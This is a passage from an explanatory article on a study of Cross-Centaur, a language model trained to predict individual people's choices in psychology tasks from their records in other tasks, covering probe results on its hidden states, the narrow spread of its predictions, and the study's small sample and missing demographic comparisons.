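|---|---|---|
| One-shot gamble | 0.505 | 0.520 |
| Temporal discounting | 0.294 | 0.292 |
| Shuffled cards | 1.633 | 1.630 |
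| Public goods game | 0.870 | 0.865 |
| Social value orientation | 1.618 | 1.649 |
| Ultimatum game | 1.830 | 1.777 |

Cross-Centaur did better on nine of the 12 tasks, but mostly by less than 0.01. Its average gain was 0.006, compared with 0.03 to 0.08 in the main comparison. It did worse on the lotteries and on dividing money with a stranger, two of the tasks in which individual preferences should matter most. Its largest gain was 0.053, on the ultimatum game.

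In the same set of results, the average gain over Centaur was only 0.006 for new people on familiar tasks. On the lotteries, for instance, both models scored 0.411. The small gains on unfamiliar tasks may therefore have less to do with the tasks being unfamiliar than with some other difference between these tests and the main comparison. They don't necessarily show that the model learned little that applies beyond the tasks it trained on.

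Asano and colleagues did not repeat the record swap for these tasks, so the gain on the ultimatum game could come from better predictions about people in general rather than from using the person's choices in another task.

### Traces of the person inside the model

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. Asano and colleagues tested whether these contain information about a person's tendencies, such as how often they choose the riskier lottery. They gave the model a person's record in one task and the rules of another. They then trained a small separate network, called a probe, to use the hidden states to predict whether the person would score above the median in the second task. Random guessing would be right about half the time.

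On tradeoff tasks, the probe was right 74.9% of the time with Cross-Centaur's hidden states and 54.2% with Centaur's when the record came from another tradeoff task. When the record came from a different group of tasks, it was right 47.7% of the time, no better than guessing. On social tasks, accuracy was 60.8% with a record from the same group and 55.3% with one from a different group, and it was about the same with the untuned model's hidden states. The tradeoff results match the swapped-record test, in which the person's own record helped within the group but not between groups.

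For bandit and structure tasks, the probe reached 60.9% and 63.2% with records from other task groups, although the person's own record hardly improved the predicted choices. Most scores in these two groups measure how well people perform, so the hidden states may contain information about general ability or effort that Cross-Centaur does not use to predict individual choices.

Asano and colleagues also plotted participants by the model's hidden states after it had processed their restless-bandit record. When the prompt included the rules of the card task, the participants lined up more clearly by the risks they took with the cards. This appears to show transfer between groups, but the plot covers one chosen pair of tasks, while the probe's 47.7% covers all such pairs for tradeoff tasks. A line fitted through thousands of hidden-state values can also separate a few hundred people partly by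 chance.

Cross-Centaur's predicted behaviour varied less than people's. In the two-armed bandit, Asano and colleagues calculated each participant's regret, the number of points by which their choices fell short of the best available option. The regret implied by the model's predictions correlated with the participants' own at 0.84, so the predictions largely distinguished good players from bad ones. However, the predicted regret covered a narrower range, so a simulated population made from these predictions would contain too few very good and very bad players.

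### A small sample and missing comparisons

The test group had about 120 people, and only about 60 of them did any one group of tasks. Asano and colleagues give margins of error for the comparison between models but not for the swap of records, so gains of a few thousandths should count as zero. The participants were all English speakers in the United States who did short laboratory tasks online. They did each task only once, so there is no retest to compare the scores with.

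The study's largest gap as a guide to choosing conditioning data is the lack of a comparison with interviews, surveys or demographics. Asano and colleagues recorded participants' age and gender, so they could at least have tested a prompt containing these two facts.

The closest evidence comes from Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They assembled Psych-201, a successor to Psych-101 that covers 208,021 participants, and tested whether facts about a participant help models predict that participant's responses. They placed a short interview before each transcript, giving the participant's age, gender, nationality and education, along with any clinical diagnosis and questionnaire answers on record. The average effect was practically zero, ranging from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations depending on the model. The facts did not help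 even in developmental experiments, where age is known to affect behaviour.

This result doesn't settle how a record of choices compares with such facts. The transcripts in Psych-201 contain the person's earlier responses in the same experiment, so age or questionnaire answers may add little. The models also weren't trained to use these facts, whereas Cross-Centaur was trained to use a record. A fair comparison would train one model on records and another on demographics or interviews from the same people, then swap each kind of data between participants and measure how much the predictions worsen.
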